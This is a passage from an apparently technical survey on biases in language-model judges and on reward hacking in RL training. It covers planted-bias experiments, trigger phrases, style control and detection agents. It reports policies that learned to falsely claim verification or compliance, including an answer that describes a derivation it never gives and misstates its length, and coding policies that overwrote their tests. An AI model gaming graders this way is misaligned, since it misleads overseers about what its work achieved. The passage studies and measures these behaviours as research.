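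A direct test would need at least three versions of each answer: the original, one with a claim of having checked the answer, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. A fourth version, with a real check written out, would show whether the judge scores actual checking higher than the claim alone. The test should include both correct and wrong answers, to show whether the claim only raises scores or also makes the judge worse at telling the two apart.

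## Features that go with high scores in unedited answers

A correlational study measures many features of unedited answers and looks for the features that preferred answers tend to have. Experiments with edited answers test one cue at a time, and researchers have to choose it in advance. A correlational study can cover cues that few of those experiments have isolated, such as claimed verification, in their natural combinations. However, it can't show whether a cue made the judge prefer an answer or merely accompanied a better one.

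### How JudgeProfile measures 87 attributes

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Most pairs have a reference label showing which response is better. The labels come from people in nine datasets, language models in two, and benchmark criteria in six. The 21 judges are from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Muse and Kimi families, and none are from OpenAI or Anthropic.

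Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair. In separate calls, it also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, naming the response that had more of each attribute, whether or not that made it better. The researchers asked each question with the responses in both orders and used the result only if the judge named the same response both times.

Coverage is the share of pairs with such a consistent result. Accuracy is the share of those pairs, excluding ties, in which the response with more of the attribute is also the better one according to the reference label. Strength is how far accuracy is from 0.5. Cao and colleagues report the mean coverage across judges and the median accuracy and strength. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs on verification and gives a consistent result for 218 of them, and the response with more verification is better according to the reference label in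 138 of those. Coverage is then 21.8%, accuracy 63.3% and strength 0.133.

Accuracy therefore describes what people, other models and benchmarks preferred, and not what these 21 judges preferred. To study the judges' own preferences, Cao and colleagues fitted a regression to each judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

$d_k$ is 1 if the judge consistently finds more of attribute $k$ in response A, −1 if it consistently finds more in B, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ measures how strongly the attribute predicts the verdict when the other attributes stay the same, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into a probability. The last column of the table gives the average absolute value of each weight, scaled so that the mean across attributes is 1.

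| | Coverage | Accuracy | Strength | Size of weight in judges' verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer correctness | 34.9% | 78.8% | 0.288 | 3.94 |
| Assertiveness | 48.7% | 64.9% | 0.149 | 0.64 |
| Verification | 21.8% | 63.3% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| Formatting | 37.7% | 61.2% | 0.112 | 0.41 |
| Verbosity | 65.4% | 58.7% | 0.087 | 0.80 |
| Hedging | 35.1% | 54.3% | 0.043 | 0.57 |
| Self-correction | 9.5% | 51.8% | 0.018 | 0.98 |

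### What the reference labels favour

An accuracy above 50% is unremarkable in these data, because 84 of the 87 attributes reach it, including near-opposites such as assertiveness and hedging, or verbosity and conciseness (54.7%). One likely reason is that fuller responses contain more of almost everything. Consistent results for opposite attributes may also come from different pairs. Assertiveness ranks only 45th of the 87 attributes by strength, and verification, formatting, verbosity and self-correction rank lower.

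The figure for assertiveness is consistent with the editing experiments in which adding a phrase such as "definitely" usually did not raise an answer's score. Those experiments changed the wording of a fixed answer, whereas an unedited answer may be more assertive because a more knowledgeable model wrote it.

The pooled figures also combine datasets that differ widely. The more verbose response is the one labeled better 79% of the time in Nectar, where language models supplied the labels, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, a benchmark that includes comparisons based on correctness. The pooled 58.7% for verbosity averages these opposite tendencies, so a different mix of datasets would change it. The association with formatting also reverses between datasets.

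Verification and self-correction both involve looking for errors, yet their accuracies differ by 11.5 points. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because even at 9.5% coverage a typical judge has about 4,500 usable pairs for self-correction. A more plausible explanation is that a visible correction shows that the response contained a mistake, while a check can confirm an answer that was right from the start. Self-correction is also rare, so its pairs may come from different kinds of questions than the verification pairs.

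The 63.3% for verification is weak evidence that claiming to have checked an answer is rewarded in itself. The list of attributes has only one entry for verification, so a judge that accepts "I have double-checked this" as verification counts it together with worked substitutions. Even if judges counted only worked checks, labels based purely on correctness would produce the same 63.3% if the response with more checking was the correct one that often.

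### What the judges favour

Final-answer correctness has one of the largest weights in the judges' own verdicts, and all the surface features in the table have below-average weights. Small weights do not rule out a large bias, because many of the 87 attributes overlap. If headings raise a judge's scores, the regression may divide that effect between formatting, organisation and readability. The weight for self-correction looks high, but its sign is not given, so it could reflect a reward, a penalty or a mixture of the two across judges. Self-correction also affects few verdicts because it is rare.

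Judges differ in what they favour. When the regression used the same attribute comparisons for all judges, formatting had the largest positive weight for Mistral-Small-24B. No other judge in that analysis had formatting, assertiveness, verification or verbosity among its top three. Mistral gave its overall verdicts with an extra system prompt, which may partly explain the difference.

The study's sample of RM-Bench, one of the six benchmarks, provides a more direct test. Each pair contains a plain response labeled better and a more elaborate, formatted one labeled worse. The judges chose the plain response 65% of the time on average. Kimi-K3 chose it 83.6% of the time and Mistral only 29.7%, although Mistral reached 82.1% on another benchmark, RewardBench 2. These pairs do not separate formatting from length, but they show that some judges often choose the worse response when it is more elaborate.

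Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's weights with weights fitted to the reference labels, which raised average accuracy on RM-Bench from 65% to 94%. Plain responses nearly always win in this sample, so the gain probably arose because the regression could use length and formatting to identify the labelled winner. On a dataset where elaborate responses usually win, the same procedure could make a judge favor them.

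Judges also agree more about surface features than about correctness. When two judges prefer different responses, they agree on which response is more verbose in 92.5% of cases, which contains more verification in 87.9%, and which is more assertive in 85.0%, but they agree on which has the more correct final answer in only 66.0%. Part of this gap exists because disagreement about correctness often leads judges to prefer different responses. When two judges prefer the same response, they agree on correctness in 91.9% of cases. These figures exclude comparisons in which either judge was inconsistent.

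### Style control in model rankings

Public leaderboards use a similar regression to separate a model's strength from the style of its answers. Most of the evidence comes from human votes, but the method works with any pairwise verdicts, including those of language-model judges. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method for Chatbot Arena as "style control".

The starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chat model a strength $\beta$ and estimates the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. Style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

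$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

$z_f$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $f$, and $\gamma_f$ is the effect of that feature on the vote. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. It divides the gap between the two values by their sum, then normalises the result. Before normalisation, a gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20.

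Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes when its answer is longer by one unit of $z$, and in 53.9% when the answers are equally long. The log-odds are ln(60/40) = 0.405 and ln(53.9/46.1) = 0.156. The difference, 0.249, is the coefficient for length that LMSYS estimated from its votes. If A's answers are nearly always one unit longer, an ordinary ranking puts A about 70 points ahead of B, on the usual scale where 400 points mean tenfold odds. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length and leaves a lead of 27.

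The example works only because A sometimes writes answers as short as B's. If A's answers were always one unit longer, and there were no votes on other models, the regression could not separate the effect of A's strength from the effect of its longer answers.

In LMSYS's data, length had a much larger coefficient than lists (0.031), headers (0.024) or bold (0.019). Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for longer answers. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model kept its place, but Grok-2, one of three models tied for second, fell to 5th.

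### How much current rankings change

Rankings that include many recent models can change considerably. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare anonymous answers from two models. Its main analysis covers 137,113 votes on 116 models and controls for headers, lists, bold, code blocks and emojis.

The adjusted ratings had a correlation of 0.985 with the original ones, yet some models moved many places. Mistral-medium-2508 fell from 2nd to 15th, mistral-large-2512 from 3rd to 24th, and mistral-small-2603 from 9th to 33rd. GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Such moves can occur despite the high correlation because a small change in rating can move a model past many others with similar ratings.

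Zilinskas and colleagues then added length, readability, vocabulary variety and sentence structure to the regression. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48. On the same set of votes, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold type went with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, and with 11.0% higher odds when it also included the added features. Length went with 8.3% higher odds.

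Bold type was therefore a stronger predictor than length on Compar:IA, while length was the stronger predictor in LMSYS's study. The two studies scale their features differently and cover different models, languages and users, so the contrast isn't evidence that voters have come to care more about bold type.

### What the adjustment misses and what it removes

Style control removes only the influence of the features it measures and of features correlated with them. LMSYS's four variables include neither tone nor vocabulary variety. On Compar:IA, greater vocabulary variety within short stretches of text went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, a larger increase than for bold type. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to sentiment and emojis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models on Chatbot Arena seemed more emotionally expressive.

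None of these versions has a variable for hedges, assertive phrases or claims of having checked an answer. If claiming to have checked an answer wins votes, the regression attributes most of that effect to the model that makes the claim. Style control reduced the measured gain of at least one trained policy, but any remaining gain could still come from unmeasured cues.

A developer could add a variable for claimed verification to the regression, but this fails in the case that matters most, when one policy ends every answer with "I have verified this" and no other model ever does. The variable then has the same value in every comparison involving that policy, so the regression cannot separate the sentence's effect from the policy's strength. To separate them, the developer would have to run an editing experiment, removing the sentence from some answers and collecting new verdicts.

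The opposite error occurs when a measured feature accompanies real quality. In the example with models A and B, voters might not care about length, and A's longer answers might win more often because they cover more of the question. The vote shares would be the same, so style control would still take 43 points from A, even though A had earned them with more complete answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its sentiment adjustment, since a positive tone may go with better answers.

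Outside measurements of capability can help show which error is larger. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with external benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measured capability better than the original ranking. They recommend publishing both the original and adjusted rankings so that readers can see which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

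## Training runs in which the bias or the phrase was planted

Experiments with edited answers and studies of finished answers both measure the judge, but researchers have to train a policy to find out how it comes to use a cue. Ordinary training runs are hard to interpret because the judge has many biases at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Some researchers therefore plant the flaw themselves, either by adding a known bias to the judge's score or by teaching the policy phrases whose acceptance rates they have already measured.

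### A known bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which keeps the bias separate from the rest of the score. Two judges, both running Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. One grades it against a rubric and returns a clean score from 0 to 1. The other checks only whether the answer has a particular feature. The policy's reward is

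$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it does not. The bonus $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs, so an answer with a clean score of 0.6 earns 1.1 if it has the feature. The clean score is still a language model's opinion and only stands in for true quality. As a check, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, and their scores differed from the clean ones by 0.095 on average.

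Each run planted one of four biases. The lexical bias rewarded particular words, such as "empower" or a closing "feel free to ask". The tone bias rewarded polite or reassuring endings, such as blessings, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure. The self-praise bias is the closest to claimed verification. Policies trained with it ended their answers by saying that the answer complied with the instructions or met the user's needs.

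Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with constraints) and HealthBench (medical questions). They did eight runs, one for each of four biases on each dataset. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bias, and the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

They date the onset to the first step at which two conditions hold. The average gap between the biased and clean scores must reach 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, which means that 16%, 20% or 24% of the answers receive the bonus of 0.5. Among answers with a biased score of at least 0.99, the share in which a text-matching rule finds the feature must also reach 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. This share probably overstates how common the feature is overall, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to be counted in this group, while an answer without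 it needs 0.99.

The three gap thresholds and four share thresholds give twelve possible onsets. The table shows the most common onset and the range of all twelve. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful answers early in training. The last column is the trained policy's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for HealthBench.

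| | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

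Training without a planted bias raised the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six policies that exploited a bias scored lower than the policies trained without one. On HealthBench, the lexical and tone runs still ended slightly above the starting score. Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but lowered the scores the most.

A benchmark with its own language-model judge can fail to show such damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares pairs of answers, the policy trained on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the answers exploiting the bias happened to match that judge's preferences.

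### Why some cues appear earlier than others

Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the onsets by how closely each feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If 5% of successful answers and 9% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is (0.05/0.95)/(0.09/0.91), or 0.53. A feature with an odds ratio above 1 appears more often in successful answers, so rewarding those answers also makes the feature more common. When the ratio is below 1, rewarding successful answers makes the feature less common, and the bonus has to overcome this effect.

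On both datasets, the three onsets come in the order this explanation predicts. Chance alone would produce this result one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but weak.

The runs with other bonus sizes further weaken the claim that features with lower odds ratios take longer to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated the VerInstruct format run and the HealthBench lexical run with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and report that the pattern held, but their figures show the opposite. With a bonus of 0.3, the lexical feature had the lower odds ratio (0.79 against 0.88) but appeared 183 steps earlier. With a bonus of 1.0, its odds ratio was again lower (0.87 against 0.95) and it appeared 192 steps earlier. The comparison mixes two datasets, which may differ in other ways. The odds ratios are also unstable. In the main format run, the ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first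 30.

An odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. Two of the eight policies never exploited their bias. Those runs rewarded polite closings on VerInstruct and the three-part format on HealthBench. Both features are unusual for their tasks, and Wang, Hao and colleagues think this is why the policies didn't exploit them. They suggest that longer training would have led to exploitation but did not test this.

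### How fast the cues spread

After the onset, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the format run. On HealthBench, the lexical feature went from 20% of high-scoring answers at step 93 to 60% at step 111. If it followed the S-shaped curve of a spreading template, its odds doubled about every 7 steps. The format feature took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, a doubling time of about 180 steps.

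Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the slow spread to the required format being hard to write. When they asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it succeeded in all 300 trials for the lexical bias, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. This explanation is plausible, but only one feature was difficult. The three-part structure may also have conflicted with some VerInstruct instructions, which would have lowered the clean score.

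The size of the bonus mattered more before the onset than after it. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the lexical feature reached 20% of high-scoring answers at steps 139, 93 and 80. It then took 29, 18 and 20 more steps to reach 60%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain this. Early in training, most of the variation within a group comes from differences in the clean score, so a larger bonus has more effect. Once many answers have the feature, the bonus produces much of the variation, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels most of the effect of its size.

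The format feature reached 20% at almost the same step with all three bonuses (171, 171 and 169), but its reported onset moved from step 316 with the smallest bonus to step 262 with the largest. This is probably because the onset rule measures the gap in points, so with a larger bonus, fewer exploiting answers are enough to reach the threshold. Part of the bonus's apparent effect on onset may therefore come from how onset is measured.

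### Two score levels by design

CHERRL cannot show whether ordinary judges create a high-score mode, because it adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 points to any answer with the feature. The reward therefore has two levels from the start, and a growing share of answers moves from the lower to the higher.

Even so, a histogram would not necessarily have two peaks. If the clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the two groups are 3.3 standard deviations apart and easy to see. If the standard deviation is 0.3, they are only 1.7 apart and merge into one peak. The published training curves show averages, so we cannot tell from them which happened.

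An ordinary judge's bonus for self-praise probably varies from answer to answer, so the same spread of self-praise could look much more like a gradual rise in scores. The speed of the spread is the more transferable result, although each combination of bias, dataset and bonus was run only once, with one small policy and one judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, lists CHERRL among the central results that rest on a single seed or a single pair of policy and judge.

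### Finding the onset in saved answers

A developer with an ordinary judge has no clean score to compare with the reward, so Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a language-model agent could use the training record to find when reward hacking began. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent receives the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut the policy may have learned, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step at which it became common.

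The best version, which used Qwen3.5-plus, was off by a total of 120 steps across the six onsets. The format run accounted for 82 of these, though the estimate there was still within the 142-step range. General coding agents with the same data were off by 198 to 420 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which examined answers from 16 fixed steps without comparing them with one another, found nothing in three of the six runs. Giving these monitors the scores as well did not help.

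The agent sometimes found the right step but misidentified the shortcut. A version based on a different model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, identified when self-praise began on HealthBench to within one step but labelled it a format template. A developer who acted on that label would have tried to correct the wrong bias.

A more important gap is that all six test runs contained exploitation, so the results do not show how often the agent raises a false alarm. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone is not enough to detect accepted errors, so the agent depends on its own knowledge of what makes an answer good. A policy that learns a better way to close its answers would leave a record similar to that of exploitation, with a new phrase spreading among high-scoring answers. Testing the agent on the two runs without exploitation, and on runs with real improvement, would show whether it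 can tell exploitation and real improvement apart.

### A trigger word in a rule-based checker

Planting a flaw in a rule-based checker removes the uncertainty about the clean score, because a program can determine which answers are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) did this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker accepted every correct answer and any answer that contained a chosen word.

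The choice of planted word made a large difference. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly correct working. With "python", it wrote code, did not run it, and made up the output, for example −33.054 instead of 79.637. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python", and 85.6% with a checker that had no planted word.

Accuracy stopped improving with "Certainly" because the checker soon accepted nearly every answer, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from. With "python", training also reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. For each phrase, they used a correct checker to measure how much better or worse than average the answers containing it were before training. Phrases that went with better answers usually led to a plateau in accuracy,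 whether they were common or rare. Among phrases that went with worse answers, common ones caused accuracy to collapse and rare ones died out.

Self-praise in CHERRL was associated with worse answers but eventually became dominant. The difference in rewards may explain the contrast with Egashira and colleagues' result. Their checker gives at most 1 point, so adding a trigger word to an already correct answer gains nothing. The CHERRL bonus is available on every answer, so the model always has an incentive to add the feature.

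A claim of verification at the end of a full solution is probably more like "Certainly" than "python", because the policy can add it without changing the working. If so, a judge that accepted every answer with such a claim would stop the policy's accuracy from improving without destroying it.

Using a correct checker once every 10 steps largely prevented the plateau, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

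### Which phrase a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues left the judges unchanged and planted phrases in the policy. They used 14 near-empty answers, mostly from earlier tests of judges, each either a string such as "Thought process:" or a bare claim of correctness. They wanted to predict before training which answers the policy would exploit.

Their prediction uses two measurements. The propensity $\hat{p}$ is how often the policy writes the phrase before training, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge accepts it. With $N$ answers per training step, the product

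$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

is the expected number of rewarded answers per step that consist of the phrase. It is zero if the policy never writes the phrase or the judge always rejects it.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 types. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the exposure would be below 0.03, or less than one rewarded answer every 30 steps. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the phrases. Each phrase made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, with a different proportion in each of three versions of the policy. A phrase could thus be rare in one run and common in another while the judge's response to it stayed the same.

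They then trained the policy for 300 GRPO steps, with 8 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The main experiment had 36 runs and seven judges, all of which saw a reference answer and either accepted or rejected the policy's answer. In 12 runs, the policy came to exploit at least one phrase. The phrase it exploited first had the highest exposure (the product of false-positive rate and propensity) in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

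Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate looks smaller for predicting whether a phrase is exploited at all. Given a random pair of one exploited and one unexploited phrase from the runs with four of the judges, exposure ranks the exploited phrase higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. Many phrases have a false-positive rate near zero, and both measures correctly rule these out. Ranking phrases by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers, with less accurate judges treated as more exploitable, gave 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, so more accurate judges were not safer.

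The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. A further experiment with six new policies gives stronger evidence. Each new policy learned only two phrases, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of its fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure favoured one phrase and either propensity or the false-positive rate favoured the other, and they recorded their predictions before training.

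In the table, the "analysis claim" is a statement that the model has analysed the problem and that the answer is correct. The "theorem claim" is a statement that theorems prove the answer correct, without the theorems themselves. The "system notice" imitates an instruction that all checks must pass. Percentages are the judge's acceptance rates.

| Phrase with higher exposure | Exposure | Onset (step) | Other phrase | Exposure | Onset (step) |
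|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis claim (61%) | 3.33 | 60 | Theorem claim (90%) | 1.35 | none |
| Analysis claim (61%) | 3.37 | 50 | Theorem claim (90%) | 0.89 | 70 |
| Curly bracket (69%) | 4.33 | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.46 | 50 |
| Curly bracket (69%) | 4.55 | 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | 1.24 | 170 |
| Theorem claim (90%) | 3.23 | 60 | System notice (30%) | 1.43 | none |
| Theorem claim (90%) | 3.66 | 50 | System notice (30%) | 1.55 | none |

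In the first run, for example, the analysis claim made up 2.13% of the policy's answers and the judge accepted 61% of those answers, which gives an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.33. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the phrase with the higher exposure, which in four runs was a bare claim of correctness.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure about halved the time to onset. From this relationship, Lyu and colleagues predicted that exploitation would begin at step 82 in the first run in the table, with a range of 44 to 153. They observed it at step 60. All six onsets fell within their predicted ranges, but earlier than the central estimates.

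The relationship may not hold for rare phrases. The early part of an S-shaped curve is exponential, and under exponential growth, halving a phrase's starting share delays the onset by a fixed number of steps instead of doubling the wait. Lyu and colleagues also tested a formula based on exponential growth, and it matched the order of the onsets nearly as well (a rank correlation of 0.73, against −0.84 for exposure, where a negative correlation is expected). The two formulas give very different predictions for rare phrases that appear in a policy's outputs without being planted.

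Rejecting a known phrase by rule gave little protection. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one phrase blocked. In two runs, they blocked the phrase the policy had exploited first, and the policy exploited another one only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In the other two, they blocked the phrase with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same phrase as before. Fixing only the judge's most obvious flaw may therefore not change the outcome.

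### Why exploitation appeared only on hard questions

Lyu and colleagues ran each of four judges on hard and easy maths questions. Before any fine-tuning, the policy solved about 17% of the hard questions and 76% of the easy ones. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a phrase on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted 14.7% of the near-empty answers in both sets, so they were not more lenient on hard questions.

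The explanation lies in how GRPO scores a group. If a judge accepts a share $q$ of eight answers, the average reward is $q$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. (This version divides by 7 instead of 8 when computing the variance.) An accepted answer is $1-q$ above the average, so its advantage is

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the judge accepts one answer in eight, the advantage is $\sqrt{49/8}$, or about 2.5, and when it accepts six in eight, the advantage is 0.54. The same accepted phrase therefore gets more than four times as much reinforcement in the first group. At the start of the actual runs, the judges that the policy exploited accepted about 20% of all answers to hard questions and 61% to 67% of those to easy ones, so an accepted phrase had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard questions.

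On average, training reinforces a phrase only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts a phrase 60% of the time, writing it is much better than a typical attempt on hard questions, where the judge accepts 21% of answers overall. On easy questions, where the judge accepts 64%, the phrase is slightly worse than an honest attempt, so training discourages it.

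This also explains the one failed prediction among the four runs with a blocked phrase. Exposure favoured the system notice in that run, but the judge accepted the notice only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for all the policy's answers, so it had almost no advantage over ordinary attempts and did not spread. To account for this, Lyu and colleagues tested a score that replaces the false-positive rate with its margin over average acceptance, divided by the standard deviation. The new score ranked exploited phrases above unexploited ones 99.3% of the time, mainly because it ranked lower the phrases that the policy often wrote on easy questions but did not exploit.

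GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes only part of the contrast between hard and easy questions. Without it, an accepted answer would still be about 0.8 above the group's average on hard questions and 0.33 to 0.39 above it on easy ones. Some of the contrast may also come from the questions, because the hard and easy sets drew on different sources in different proportions.

The algebra example suggested the same about false claims of verification in longer answers. Such a claim should lose its advantage as the policy learns to solve the questions, unless it has already spread and stopped the policy from learning.

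### Better-accepted phrases take over

A policy can exploit several phrases one after another. In three of the six runs with two planted phrases, the lower-exposure phrase appeared 10, 20 and 130 steps after the other and had replaced it by the end of training.

Early on, most attempts in a group fail, so any phrase with a fair chance of acceptance beats the group's average. The phrase that is most often both written by the policy and accepted by the judge gets the most reinforcement. As it spreads, the group's average rises towards that phrase's acceptance rate. If nearly every answer is a curly bracket and the judge accepts 69% of them, only a phrase with a higher rate can still gain, such as "Thought process:" at 86%. Exposure therefore predicts the first exploit, while later ones depend on the acceptance rate and on whether the policy still writes the phrase.

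In the first run in the table, the theorem claim had a higher acceptance rate than the analysis claim but disappeared from the policy's answers before it could spread, so the policy kept using the analysis claim. In the last two runs, no second phrase took over, because the judge already accepted the first exploited phrase more often. In all six runs with a later exploit, including three from the other experiments, the later exploit had a higher false-positive rate than the earlier one.

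Takeovers make it harder to tell a high-score mode from an upward drift. In the third run, the acceptance rates imply that average reward would rise from about 0.2 towards 0.69 and then towards 0.86. With a judge that gives scores from 1 to 10, each new template might score only slightly higher than the last. The policy would switch abruptly from one template to the next, but a plot of average scores over many questions could show a steady rise. A developer would have to read the answers to see the switches.

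### How far the results apply without planting

Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in 300 steps when they planted no phrases, even with their most vulnerable judge. Their results show what happens once a policy writes a phrase fairly often, but not how a policy of this size would start writing it.

Other policies have found flaws without such help. Zhao and colleagues saw one policy reduced to reasoning openers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a judge that accepts or rejects answers to maths problems. In 5 of its 10 runs, the policy collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into giving empty answers. They also describe coding experiments in which a policy could overwrite the program that tested its work. Two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone.

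Fine-tuning data can plant an exploit by accident. In the same coding experiments, researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheats, before reinforcement learning. Two of them, both Qwen models, started cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the true quality of their work collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. That share is lower than the 3% to 3.8% planted in Lyu and colleagues' two-phrase runs, so those shares are not unrealistic, at least for a developer who trains on another model's answers without filtering them.

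The results on near-empty answers may not carry over to surface cues in full solutions. Lyu and colleagues' detectors exclude any response that gives a boxed final answer or contains real mathematical work, so a worked solution that ends with "I have verified this" would not count as any of the 14 types. Policies also write such assurances far more readily than a lone bracket. Qwen3-4B produced self-praise in 95% of trials when asked to, and it already produced some before training made it common. A cue that starts in a few percent of answers does not need to be planted to reach the exposures in these experiments, provided the judge rewards it enough.

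## Policies that learned to declare their own success

The planted experiments don't show whether a policy will start claiming success when nobody has deliberately rewarded such claims. Three studies from 2026 trained policies against judges with no planted bias. In each, at least one policy learned to describe its own answers as correct, complete or compliant.

### A derivation described but not given

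Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways of preparing small Qwen2.5 policies for training on rubric scores. In both, only a larger teacher model, Qwen2.5-32B, is given the rubric for each question. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes four complete answers per question and the policy learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the policy writes the answer and learns, token by token, to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to the next token. After either method, the researchers trained the policy with GRPO, using Qwen3-32B to mark each rubric criterion as met or not met.

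On RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions, the fine-tuned policy increasingly described answers instead of giving them. One question asked for a derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probabilities of a physical system's states, under a minimum-separation constraint. The policy's answer states that it includes the derivation, lists the derivation's parts in order, and claims that the argument is factual, the text is at least 7,000 words long and the rubric criteria are met. It contains no derivation, but the judge gave it full marks. The claimed length is almost certainly false too, because the judge could take in at most 8,192 tokens and 7,000 English words normally need more. The distilled policy wrote out explicit formulas for the same question and scored 0.648.

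A keyword and phrase search of the fine-tuned policy's answers after 600 steps of GRPO flagged 75.2% of them for mentioning the rubric or making statements about their own correctness, structure, length or numerical requirements. Wang, Shi and colleagues then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers. It could give no credit for such claims alone and had to provide a supporting quotation for every content criterion it marked as met. The last row of the table comes from a separate run, in which the search looked for outlines instead of claims.

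| | Answers flagged | Original mean | Mean after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO (step 600) | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Distillation, then GRPO (step 600) | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |
| Fine-tuning with a revised teacher prompt, then GRPO (step 896) | 42.6% | 0.677 | 0.362 |

In the first run, the regraded mean still includes the original scores of the answers without a flag. The search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, so the average loss per flagged answer was

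$$\frac{0.8297 - 0.4040}{3082/4096} \approx 0.57$$

The flagged answers lost more than half of their credit when regraded. Scores on these questions run from 0 to 1, so the answers must have averaged at least 0.77 before regrading and at most 0.43 after.

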